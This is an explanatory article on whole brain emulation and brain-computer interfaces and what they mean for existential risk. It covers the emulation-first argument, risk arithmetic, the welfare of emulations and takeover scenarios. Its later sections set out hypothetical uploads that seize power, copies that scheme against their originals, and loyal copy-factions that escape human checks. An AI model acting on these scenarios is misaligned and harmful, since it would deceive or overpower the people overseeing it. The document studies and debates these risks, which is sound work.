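# Whole brain emulation and brain-computer interfaces: their bearing on existential risk and on estimates of AI risk

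## What brain emulation and brain-computer interfaces are

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would run a copy of a particular brain as software. The copy, also called an upload, would reproduce the causal workings of the original closely enough to think and act as that brain would. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from a living brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Human emulations do not exist, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* places them a few decades off. Surgeons have already implanted BCIs in paralysed patients, and China approved one for commercial sale in March 2026. Both technologies come up in discussions of existential risk because they could affect which kinds of advanced minds appear first and who controls them.

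### Three steps to an emulation

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and running a model built from both.

Researchers record neural activity while the animal is alive. Electrodes in the tissue detect the electrical pulses, or spikes, of single neurons to the millisecond. Microscopes cover far more cells at lower speed, using fluorescent indicators that brighten when a neuron fires. Experimenters can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light (optogenetics) and see which others respond, which distinguishes cause from coincidence. Modellers use the recordings to set the numbers in the model, such as firing rates, and to check whether the finished model behaves like the original.

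Technicians map a brain after death by fixing it chemically, cutting it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and imaging every section with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules at each connection, which help determine how strongly one neuron acts on another. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve the connections, and it keeps the labels on proteins intact.

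In the third step, programmers represent each neuron as a set of equations. The simplest models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Detailed models divide the cell into compartments and simulate the ion channels in its membrane. Programmers then link the model neurons according to the connectome and attach a simulated body, which lets the model receive sights and sounds and produce movement. If the model's activity or behaviour differs from the animal's, something is missing from the data or the equations.

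For human brains, the sequence fails at its first step. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible, so the builders of a human emulation would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, using relations learned in smaller animals. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats a brain scan and knowledge of how neurons behave as equally necessary, because the scan supplies a particular person's wiring, and even a perfect scan can't be turned into a working emulation without knowing how the scanned parts behave.

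Building an emulation might nevertheless take less theory than one would expect. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap on which later surveys build, suppose that builders would need only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that carry it from one moment to the next. They would not have to know why a patch of cortex is organised as it is, or how the whole brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders would need some theory, at least to recognise which data matter. Update rules, in the narrower sense of rules for learning, describe how neurons and their connections change with experience, over seconds to weeks. A model without them might talk like its original for a few minutes but keep no lasting memory of the conversation.

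The scheme also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail between atoms and whole brain regions, finer events stop affecting larger-scale behaviour. Computers have such a level, so an emulator of an old machine can reproduce its bits and logic operations and ignore the currents in its transistors. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent fluids, which have no such level. Most participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to their roadmap expected the necessary detail to lie between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells.

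### Imitating a brain and copying a person

Zanichelli and colleagues follow the 2008 roadmap in using "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs and "emulation" for one that does so by reproducing the system's internal causes. Sandberg and Bostrom also define the terms formally. A brain in state x(t) that receives input I moves to state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with states X(t) and its own transition function F simulates the brain if its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the brain's when both start in matching states and receive the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same function as f once each model state is paired with a brain state. No model could meet this standard exactly, because small differences grow in chaotic systems and even three neurons can form such a system. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a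 weaker test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can copy the author's style and opinions, but the diary contains far less information than the author's brain. If a user mentions a childhood event that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely invent a memory, whereas an emulation would retrieve the real one or report that it had none.

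Apart from mechanism, emulations also differ in whose brain they reproduce, and Sandberg and Bostrom's list of success criteria provides a useful scale. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity without being any particular person. An "individual" emulation would resemble one brain more than any other and would retain most of that person's memories and skills. The higher criteria are that the emulation could fill the person's place in society, that it would be conscious, and that it would count as the same person surviving. Sandberg and Bostrom leave these largely unexamined because they consider them poorly understood and hard to test. The individual kind matters most in the debate about risk, since the hope is to copy someone whose character other people already know.

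A model built from one person's brain data is not necessarily an emulation of that person. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the Digital Twin Brain, in which Lu and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion model neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Schons adds in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the scans guiding it came from one man, the mathematician Jianfeng Feng. But the structural scans divided his brain into cubes three millimetres across, too coarse to show most of what is distinctive about his wiring, and the modellers filled in the individual connections from probabilities.

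### Reading from and writing to a living brain

A brain-computer interface leaves the brain in place. Hong Bo, a biomedical engineer at Tsinghua University, explains in People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* that the device opens a path between the brain and outside equipment that bypasses peripheral nerves and muscles. Signals can travel in either direction, and the hardware can sit outside the head or under the skull.

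Hospitals commonly use external devices to read brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltages through the scalp with millisecond timing, but each signal blends the activity of millions of neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the whole brain, but averages tens of thousands of neurons over a second or more. Implants give a sharper signal but require surgery. NEO, the coin-sized implant that China approved, has eight sensors and rests on the dura mater, the membrane around the brain. According to *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026), NEO decodes the intention to move and drives an air-powered glove, so that people with spinal cord injuries in the neck can grasp objects again. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, places 1,024 electrodes inside the cortex. *Neuralink receives FDA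 approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that the US regulator has let the company begin a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that normally precedes a request for market approval.

Devices that write send energy into the brain. Transcranial magnetic stimulation sends magnetic pulses through the skull. Deep brain stimulation uses implanted electrodes, and neurologists have long used it to treat the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Both act on large populations of neurons and cannot target a single cell. Some implants both read and write. Dhawan reports that CorTec's Brain Interchange System reads and stimulates the brain in a closed loop to help stroke patients recover movement. In April 2026 it received a US designation that gives developers closer contact with the regulator but is not approval.

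None of this amounts to a partial emulation. The patient's own brain still does the thinking, and Schons estimates that the Neuralink implant can pick out about 300 to 1,200 of its roughly 86 billion neurons.

### Routes to human-level machine intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three ways of reaching it. The first is de novo AI, which developers design and train from scratch, as they do today's large language models. The second is brain-like, or neuromorphic, AI, which borrows principles or algorithms from the brain without copying any particular person. Eth notes that Bostrom has ranked this route the least safe. The third is emulation, which copies one person's brain. A species-generic emulation, however faithful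 its biology, counts as brain-like AI because it doesn't reproduce any person's memories or character.

Enhancing people through brain-computer interfaces differs from all three in that it adds to the abilities of living people and need not produce an independent machine mind, though the equipment connected to the brain may well contain AI.

The same laboratory result can still be useful to all of these efforts. Khanna and colleagues (2024), whose work Zanichelli and colleagues summarise, recorded 272 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of five people during neurosurgery. Before a person spoke, the activity of these neurons reflected the structure of the coming word in a specific order.

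An interface could decode this signal to let a computer speak a word that a paralysed patient forms. Someone building an emulation would use the finding as a test, since a faithful model should go through the same sequence before the same word. A designer of brain-like AI could copy the planning scheme and ignore everything else about the five people. The finding is least useful for de novo AI. Its developers might compare it with how a language model prepares its next words, but they do not need it for training, and if they rebuilt their system around it, they would be building brain-like AI instead. The decoding that helps the patient could also expose words that a person has chosen not to say.

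### Existential risk and the order of inventions

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second kind includes disasters that people survive, such as the rise of a worldwide regime that could never fall. Billions of people might live under it for thousands of years, but they could not reform their institutions, correct the ruling doctrine or build any future that the rulers forbade. Humanity would lose almost everything it might have become, as it would through extinction. Past dictatorships killed millions but were not existential catastrophes, because they were not permanent. Rulers died, officials defected, foreign armies intervened and the survivors could start again. A technology that stopped dictatorships from ending in these ways would make the loss irreversible.

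An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely but is not itself one. *Neurotechnology*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Jack Rafferty's (2020) argument that brain-computer interfaces are such a factor because they could make a robust totalitarian state significantly more likely. Arguments like this concern conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that a stated course of events occurs. A high conditional risk can add little to the total risk if that course of events is unlikely. In a hypothetical case, a course of events with a 1% chance of occurring and a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does would add 0.2 percentage points.

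Probabilities of this kind depend partly on which technology arrives first. Bostrom introduced the term differential technological development in 2002 for attempts to change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. The idea appeals to people who doubt that anyone can stop a technology for good but think its timing can be influenced. Applied to brains, it could mean funding emulation research to bring about an emulation-first scenario, in which human emulations exist before any other kind of AGI.

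Such a plan can fail in two ways. First, AGI's lead over emulation may be too large. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI were due in 2040 and emulation in 2070. A programme that brought emulation forward by ten years would still leave AGI first. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had already listed the risk of AI overtaking emulation. Second, developers may use findings from emulation research to build other kinds of AI, which is known as spillover. If this brought AGI forward to 2037, the world would have three fewer years to prepare and would still have no emulations when AGI arrived.

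### Where writers disagree

Supporters of emulation regard it as the safer route to advanced intelligence, because it would begin with a human mind and human values. Opponents answer that whoever owned the hardware could copy such minds at will, and that half-finished brain research could lead to brain-like AI. Some advocates of brain-computer interfaces hope that people with a fast enough link to computers could keep pace with machines, while Rafferty and others fear that a government could use the same link to detect or suppress dissent. Others think de novo AI will settle the outcome before human emulations or powerful interfaces are ready.

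## The case for emulating people before building other advanced AI

Supporters of developing emulations first point out that developers of AI built from scratch have to give it goals compatible with human survival (alignment), and that good behaviour during training doesn't prove they have succeeded. An emulation of a person would start with that person's goals. Its makers could test it in simulated situations, restart it from a saved state if something went wrong, and run as many copies as their hardware allowed. If the original were a capable safety researcher, the copies could work out how to make later AI systems safe.

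### Salamon and Shulman's argument

Salamon makes this case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She expects AGI of any kind to change the world quickly. Once someone has written the first such program, its owners can copy it as fast as any other software, so the computers that exist by then could soon be running billions of copies. Faster hardware would make each copy think faster, and copies of a single mind would cooperate more easily than strangers do. A system as good at AI research as its designers could also improve itself. Salamon thinks that most ways of rearranging the world on this scale would kill us, and that possible minds differ enormously in what they value. She compares designing one that would leave human life intact to threading a needle.

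People could copy an emulation and speed it up in the same way. Salamon sees an advantage in emulations because humans are relatively well understood. An emulation would have human values, and people have long experience of how humans act on them. That experience is mixed, and her slide at this point shows marching soldiers.

Salamon doesn't think a world of emulations would last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so the world would move on to AGI unless research stopped for good. Emulations might also change before then. Experimenters could try variations on a brain or its education and copy whichever worked best. A government could keep restoring workers to a state in which they held the approved goals. A clan of copies of one person could take over by economic means or by hacking. Competition might erode human values if employers learned to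 engineer job skills without the rest of a human personality, a possibility she takes from an essay by Bostrom.

She thinks the present world is also unstable and could end in extinction, totalitarianism, or an intelligence explosion that people either control or fail to control. She concludes that passing through a period of emulation would probably improve the odds of a good ending.

Salamon's main reason concerns arms races, in which developers who fear losing have an incentive to skip safety work. She imagines a leader who is four years ahead, her estimate of the United States' lead in building the atomic bomb. If that leader built emulations first and ran them a thousand times faster than biological brains, the emulated staff would have four thousand subjective years in which they could design safeguards. At a hundred times the speed, they would have four hundred.

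This arithmetic works best for tasks that consist of thinking. A month-long training run would last 83 subjective years for staff running at a thousand times human speed, so they couldn't learn much by repeated experiment. The lead would last four years only if rivals could not steal the emulation files or reach AGI by another route.

But Salamon sees an advantage in the slowness of computers. She cites a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Because emulations would speed up along with the hardware, they would never see computers get faster, and could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

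Salamon also describes how developers could test one emulated person repeatedly from the same saved state, learn how that person behaves in a narrow role, and staff an institution with copies in such roles. Such an institution might be more predictable than any group of ordinary people. She compares it to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching. She calls it dystopic and accepts that moral objections might rule it out. Even without such a system, she thinks emulations might take a longer view than we do because they could live indefinitely, and might take warnings of further upheaval more seriously because they had already lived through one.

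Salamon is least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, because the hardware, imaging and neuroscience it requires would also help developers of brain-like AI. She concludes only that speeding up emulation is worth investigating.

### Later versions of the case

People who think safety research is falling behind usually want to slow AI down or make the researchers more productive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue in which the researcher davidad discusses his emulation plan with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, opens with another option, running the same researchers faster as emulations. The introduction compares this with OpenAI's proposal for an automated alignment scientist and suggests that a human copy might offer a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. Developers who handed safety research to an accurate emulation would be trusting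 a colleague rather than a language model whose goals they can't yet verify.

Emulations might make AI safer even if few of them were researchers. Human supervisors can't read everything a fast AI system produces, but many sped-up copies of a supervisor might. Businesses that could hire emulations would need other AI less. A society worried about criminals who could copy themselves would probably police its large computers before AGI arrived. But an economy full of emulations would grow faster and have more money to spend on AI, and employers would still want AI that needed no rest and had no rights.

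The Foresight Institute, which funds emulation research, hopes for a different benefit. In its account of a May 2024 workshop of sixty experts in Berkeley, it suggests that emulation could teach researchers enough about human nature to help them align AGI. Some participants favoured detailed digital copies of the brain. Others preferred low-fidelity models that combine partial brain maps, animal studies and existing AI, which they expected to be quicker and cheaper. A low-fidelity model may well teach researchers something about human values. But if it doesn't reproduce a particular person, nobody knows its character in advance, so it lacks the advantage Salamon had in mind.

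In *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, Yudkowsky tells Faggella that he doubts anyone will solve alignment within a few years and would rather see people become more intelligent first. Like those who favor emulation first, he wants better human minds before AGI, but his preference doesn't depend on emulation.

Shulman (2023) later described a different order in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*. He warns that spillover could produce AGI before anyone emulates a particular person, but he considers emulation a relatively promising project to attempt with the help of early AGI, which he says could develop the technology quickly. This help would make emulation easier to achieve, but the first AGI would have to be safe enough to trust with the work. Emulated researchers could then reduce only the danger from the more powerful systems that followed.

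### Two dangerous transitions

The main objection to building emulations first is that people might go on to build other AI anyway. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours points out in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that emulations may be less capable than later systems. Humanity would then have to survive two transitions, first to emulations and later to more capable AI. Bostrom raises the same problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, he thinks emulation would probably make the first transition safer but is unsure whether it would lower the total risk across both.

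The objection can take the form of an inequality. Let a be the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if nobody builds emulations first. Let e be the probability that the emulation transition causes one, and let a′ be the probability that AI does so afterwards, given that humanity has survived the emulations. Humanity survives both transitions with probability (1 − e)(1 − a′), so emulation-first is safer only if

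1 − (1 − e)(1 − a′) < a

which is the same as

a′ < (a − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 20% and e is 5%. The break-even value of a′ is then 0.15 divided by 0.95, or about 15.8%. If emulations reduced the later AI risk to 15%, the total risk would be 19.25%, slightly below 20%. If they reduced it only to 17%, the total would be 21.15%, which is higher than the risk without emulations.

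The table repeats the calculation for other illustrative values.

| AI risk without emulations (a) | Risk from emulations (e) | Break-even later AI risk (a′) | Relative cut in AI risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 20% | 5% | 15.8% | 21% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% | 44% |
| 50% | 5% | 47.4% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 44.4% | 11% |

The case is easier to make to someone who is pessimistic about AI. If e is 5%, emulations must cut AI risk by only about a twentieth to break even for someone who puts that risk at 50%, but by almost half for someone who puts it at 10%. If e were as high as a, emulations would have to eliminate the later risk completely to break even. Bostrom and 80,000 Hours also find more reason to promote emulation if one is pessimistic about solving the control problem or about AI risk in general.

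*Superintelligence 27* gives several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a′ to be lower than a. The second transition should be less explosive, because emulations would already be numerous and fast when the new AI appeared. Emulations would also be closer to the AI in ability than biological people are, which should make the AI easier to control. The group leading in emulation might also extend its lead enough to develop AI without much interference from rivals.

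These reasons all assume that emulations would put enough effort into safety. If AI companies hired emulated engineers as readily as safety teams hired emulated researchers, both kinds of work would accelerate. Parliaments and regulators, still working at biological speed, would have fewer calendar years to respond. Bostrom also worries that a slower transition, though it might otherwise be easier to control, would leave several competing powers in place. The reading-group summary itself expresses doubt that emulations would arrive slowly, since progress might be abrupt.

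The value of e is just as uncertain. 80,000 Hours argues that society would probably see human emulation coming and have time to prepare, because scientists would very likely emulate a simple worm first. An emulated human might also be easier to understand than an artificial mind of equal ability. But conflict among emulations, or a regime that used them to stay in power, would raise e. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research because of what developers of other AI would learn along the way, but concedes that, given the existing danger from AGI, the risk of emulations themselves "would probably be well worth it".

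The inequality compares two sequences of events, so it can't settle whether someone should fund emulation research. A programme might barely raise the chance that emulation comes first, in which case 80,000 Hours sees less value in it. The inequality also covers the outcome in which emulations permanently stop AI research. The later risk a′ would then fall to zero, but a regime strong enough to enforce such a ban forever might itself be an existential catastrophe, and the probability of that catastrophe would belong in e.

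### Whether an emulated person would stay trustworthy

Both e and a′ depend on how far emulations would continue to behave like decent people. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* uses emulation as an existence proof. If someone scans a person's brain and runs a faster copy, the copy is more capable than the original but has almost exactly the same goals. The post adds that the copy might still scheme against the original if the original forced it to work all the time.

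Even an accurate copy of someone who wants to be free would want freedom for itself rather than for the original. Honesty or concern for strangers should therefore carry over to an emulation more reliably than loyalty to the person it came from. Even a shared value could lead to different choices. Someone who wants to stay alive would probably care much more about the electricity supply and the legal rights of software after being emulated.

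#### Errors in the copy

Copying might also fail in ways that are hard to notice. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad argues that human reactions are too fast to depend on chemicals that spread slowly through tissue. He infers that thinking happens at the synapses and through electrical activity across cell membranes, so a scan can ignore much of the rest. But the membranes contain many kinds of protein, and he suspects that much of memory lies in the density of receptors at each synapse. He estimates about a 70% chance that membrane proteins will be a serious obstacle. He gives about 30% for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which may influence how connections change.

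An argument from reaction times provides less evidence about update rules, which work more slowly. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules could get through a week of interviews and become reckless or indifferent after a simulated year. Its owners might not wait that long before using it. Bostrom notes that preserving human values may take more fidelity than producing an economically useful worker, so a company might be able to sell emulations before it could make trustworthy ones.

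#### Isolation and self-modification

80,000 Hours doubts that human motives would survive unchanged in an environment as strange as a computer. Speed would make it stranger. To an emulation running a thousand times faster than a biological brain, a friend who took ten seconds to answer would seem to take almost three hours, so most of its company would have to be other emulations, perhaps copies of itself. If it worked through Salamon's four hundred or four thousand years, it would live far longer than anyone whose character people have observed.

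Emulations might also change themselves, or their owners might change them. Salamon likens the brain to spaghetti code, which programmers find hard to alter safely, but she points out that experimenters could try many small variations and keep the ones that worked. She also warns that edited brains can become inhuman quickly. Bostrom notes that people would understand modified emulations less well than unmodified ones. Developers may therefore have to choose between an unmodified emulation that is too limited to control advanced AI and a heavily modified one that they no longer understand well.

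#### Selection among copies

A population's values can shift even if no individual changes. Suppose that 1% of emulations are willing to work without rest and ignore safety instructions, and that employers make 10% more copies of them than of the others in every round of copying. After fifty rounds, these emulations would outnumber the rest. Every emulation might still be a faithful copy of someone, and tests comparing each copy with its original would detect nothing wrong.

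#### Power

An accurate copy of a cruel person would be cruel. Choosing someone kinder would help, but even kind people are usually kept in check by others who can resist a bad plan or point out a mistake. An emulation far faster and more capable than everyone else could escape these checks. It could then cause a disaster through an experiment it believed to be harmless, or impose a way of life it sincerely thought best.

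#### Testing and other safeguards

Supporters reply that developers could look for many of these failures before giving an emulation any authority. They could run it through a simulated decade, offer it chances to lie or seize power, and ask people who knew the original whether its character had changed. They could then restore the saved state and put the emulation in another situation with no memory of the earlier ones, which nobody can do with a human candidate for high office.

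Testing an emulation's behavior can't rule out rare failures. If an emulation behaved well in 1,000 independent trials, its developers could be 95% confident only that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. A million copies, each facing one such situation, could still produce up to about 3,000 failures. The trials would also reveal little about situations the developers hadn't thought of.

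Other safeguards would limit the damage. Developers could replace each worker with a fresh copy after a few weeks. This would prevent long-term drift, but the new copy would have to learn its predecessor's discoveries from written notes. Developers could also forbid emulations from altering their own code, or require several emulations of different people to approve a change. Copying many people and enhancing the copies slowly would keep any one mind from becoming much more powerful than the others.

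These measures could plausibly keep a small team trustworthy in a secure laboratory for a few years. They would be much harder to maintain in an open market, where a rival could gain an advantage by dropping them. Salamon's plan is therefore most credible if the leading developer is well ahead and uses its lead to do safety work instead of selling copies.

### Safety methods that mistreat the emulation

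Most people would object to applying these safeguards to a biological person. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that aligning a mind that deserves moral consideration could easily wrong it. They develop the argument through Emma, a fictional emulation that a company named OpenMind builds in 2080.

OpenMind starts with an average of brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first Emma can barely think, and the company adjusts her over millions of subjective years until her thoughts become coherent. Its engineers then trick her into believing she has escaped and watch what she does. If she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, alter her and repeat the test. When she has unwanted thoughts, they induce fear or stress until the thoughts stop. They find that she does office work best if she believes she has just woken from a nap after a good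 holiday. After about ten million subjective years of this, OpenMind lets customers use her for limited tasks. Copies of her undergo roughly ten billion more subjective years of it before the company sells her widely.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this process. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her and makes her suffer. It deceives and brainwashes her, keeps her under surveillance, exploits her labour and confines her. It also stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind would have to avoid or justify all ten, and show that it had not overlooked others, including kinds of suffering humans cannot imagine. They do not claim that every emulation would be treated this way, or that ethical alignment is impossible.

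OpenMind might argue that it could give Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. Bradley and Saad answer that later kindness doesn't cancel an earlier wrong, and that a pleasant life for one copy doesn't help another copy that the company deleted. OpenMind might also argue that a less scrupulous competitor would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race that each was using as an excuse.

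This reply is weaker against someone who supports emulation-first to prevent extinction. Such a person also worries about de novo AI, which might remain dangerous even if all emulation companies behaved well. Bradley and Saad allow that harming some individuals to benefit others could be justified in principle, but they would set a high bar for it, particularly when the beneficiaries decide how much harm is acceptable.

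The problem remains even if we are uncertain about consciousness. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% probability that her interests are comparable to a human's. Even at 1%, they argue, the number of copies and the length of the process would make the expected harm enormous.

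Unlike the emulations that Salamon recommends, Emma is a composite of many people. OpenMind therefore has to build her character from scratch, and much of the brainwashing and suffering happens in the process. Developers who accurately copied a particular trustworthy person would have less reason to reshape the copy's values, but they would still want to deceive it in tests, watch its thoughts, confine it and delete some versions.

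Copying a particular person could also make consent easier to obtain. Bradley and Saad object that Emma cannot consent in advance to the process that gives her the ability to consent, and that she cannot give informed consent to treatment that depends on deceiving her. A volunteer could agree before the scan, and the copy would remember agreeing. The volunteer might also accept some deception in general terms, as patients in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo. But a copy might change its mind after the first subjective year. If its developers respected that decision, they would have to let it stop work without deleting it, and they might have to do the same for thousands of copies.

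Mistreatment could also make emulations more dangerous. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a copy turns against its original because it is forced to work, and emulated workers who discovered that they had been deceived for years might react similarly. But developers who gave up deception and confinement would lose some of their best ways of finding out which emulations were safe.

Bradley and Saad propose several ways to ease the conflict. Governments or donors could fund research on AI consciousness and welfare to clarify which systems need protection. Governments could also extend legal protections to systems that show signs of moral status, and tax both the creation or use of these systems and any treatment that would harm them if they had moral status. Bradley and Saad would delay developing such systems until people resolve the ethical problems. Delaying only emulation would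 make it harder to finish before AGI, so an emulation-first programme that followed their advice would need developers of other AI to slow down too.

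## How emulations could themselves cause a catastrophe

The case for developing emulation first depends partly on how dangerous emulations would be. Nobody can measure that risk, but writers have described several ways it could arise. One emulation might improve itself until nobody could resist it. Copies of one person might cooperate more closely than any human faction. Rival groups might fight over computers and the minds stored on them. Emulations might also displace biological people peacefully by working for less, which would be a disaster if the emulations had no experiences.

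### One upload takes power

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) divides existential catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but can never advance beyond their present condition. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly loses the things we value. In a shriek, an advanced civilisation arises but occupies an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. The first shriek Bostrom lists is "Take-over by a transcending upload".

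In one scenario, scientists upload someone before anyone has built human-level AI. The upload becomes more intelligent by running faster, adding computing resources or streamlining its architecture, and each version uses its extra intelligence to design a better successor. If this happens suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while everyone else stayed near the human level. It could then invent powerful technologies and prevent other people from uploading. The future would reflect the preferences of one selfish individual, and Bostrom says such a future could, in the worst case, be worse than worthless. The harm would be permanent because the upload wouldn't age and could block every rival.

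Whether the process accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose that each redesign doubles the upload's speed and that the first takes a year. If each redesign requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months, and ten redesigns take less than four years and leave the upload about a thousand times faster. If each requires three times as much work as the one before, the second takes eighteen months and the tenth alone takes about 38 years, which gives rivals time to catch up.

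Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, or ems, assumes something closer to the slow case. He expects brains to remain so poorly understood that engineers can make only a limited set of useful tweaks. He also expects hardware costs to rise roughly in proportion to an em's speed, so running an em a thousand times faster would take about a thousand times as much computing. Carboncopies, an emulation research group, argues that a hostile upload's power consumption and hardware purchases would reveal it, except in the few largest data centres, which it says people monitor constantly.

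In *Everything and more*, Mandelbaum (2022) doubts that emulation is a route to superintelligence of any kind, and considers it at best no more compelling than other far-flung routes. Hanson objects in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, that Mandelbaum says nothing about those other routes.

These replies are reasons to worry less about a lone upload, but they apply less to a company or government that already owns the data centre. It could skip the redesigns and run more copies of someone it trusted. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that a billionaire who leads badly today will probably build an unsuccessful organisation, but that an emulation with a thousand times more money could make a thousand times more copies of itself, all with the same goal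 and little need for management.

### Copies that act as one group

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He starts with an ordinary economic advantage. A company could save an emulated worker's state at peak alertness, start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It would then use no hardware to run workers who were tired, bored or asleep. Shulman thinks this could raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

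Most people would resist deletion, but some might regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening, because a nearly identical copy would carry on. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. The makers of the first emulations could choose to emulate people who already held such views.

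Competition would then favour these people. If wages fell to the cost of running an emulation, a lineage with even a modest advantage could outbid others for hardware. Countries that banned the practice might fall behind those that allowed it, and in an economy that doubled every few weeks, a small lead could soon become military dominance.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism would treat the loss as routine deletion and replace its members on new hardware built from the spoils of war. Hanson replies in his book that ems needn't fear death but would still fear war's destruction. An attack that destroyed the enemy's factories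 would also leave fewer spoils.

#### Why a faction of copies would be hard to stop

Human conspiracies often fail because someone talks or refuses an order. Suppose a coup requires 500 people, each with an independent 1% chance of betraying it. The probability that nobody does is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the plotters are instead 500 copies of one emulated person, all started from the same saved state, their decisions are not independent. The probability that all stay loyal could then be close to 99%, the figure for one person. Their leader could raise it further by testing the saved state for loyalty beforehand. But an argument, bribe or software attack that worked on one copy would probably work on most of them.

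The same methods could keep a government in power. It could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one tested emulation, regularly replacing them with fresh copies. It could assign a separate copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman notes that such a government could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.

Copies could also help rival governments trust each other. Suppose two hostile states want to ban a dangerous technology but fear that inspectors will steal military secrets. Each state could contribute copies of its loyal emulations to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside a program whose code both states could examine, and the team could send only short public messages. Resetting the inspectors regularly to an earlier saved copy would erase any secrets they had learned. If more states joined,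 the arrangement could grow into what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power able to control competition across the world.

Shulman concludes that superorganisms would raise the risk of a singleton with bad values but lower the risk that unrestrained competition would destroy human values. He suggests selecting and testing the first emulations for benevolence, so that any later singleton would have better values.

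#### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that shared values are hard to maintain and don't guarantee good coordination. Families and firms often have shared values, but nations rarely do to the same extent. A superorganism that kept returning to one saved state would also innovate less, because copies trained for different jobs may have no way to merge what they learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

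Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the benefits at lower cost. An em could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He accepts that copies trained for the same work would share values and coordinate a bit better, but he sees no reason for such groups to grow to cover the world.

This is a good answer to the claim that market competition would inevitably produce superorganisms. It is less convincing about governments, since a ruler might accept a less innovative police force in return for complete loyalty. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson himself expects emulation to make strong central rulers more feasible, because they could run faster than their subjects and put short-lived copies of themselves in trusted positions. He also writes in *Ems Like Alters?*, on Overcoming Bias, that if a casual attitude towards ending em lives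 makes a group of copies more productive, that attitude will dominate.

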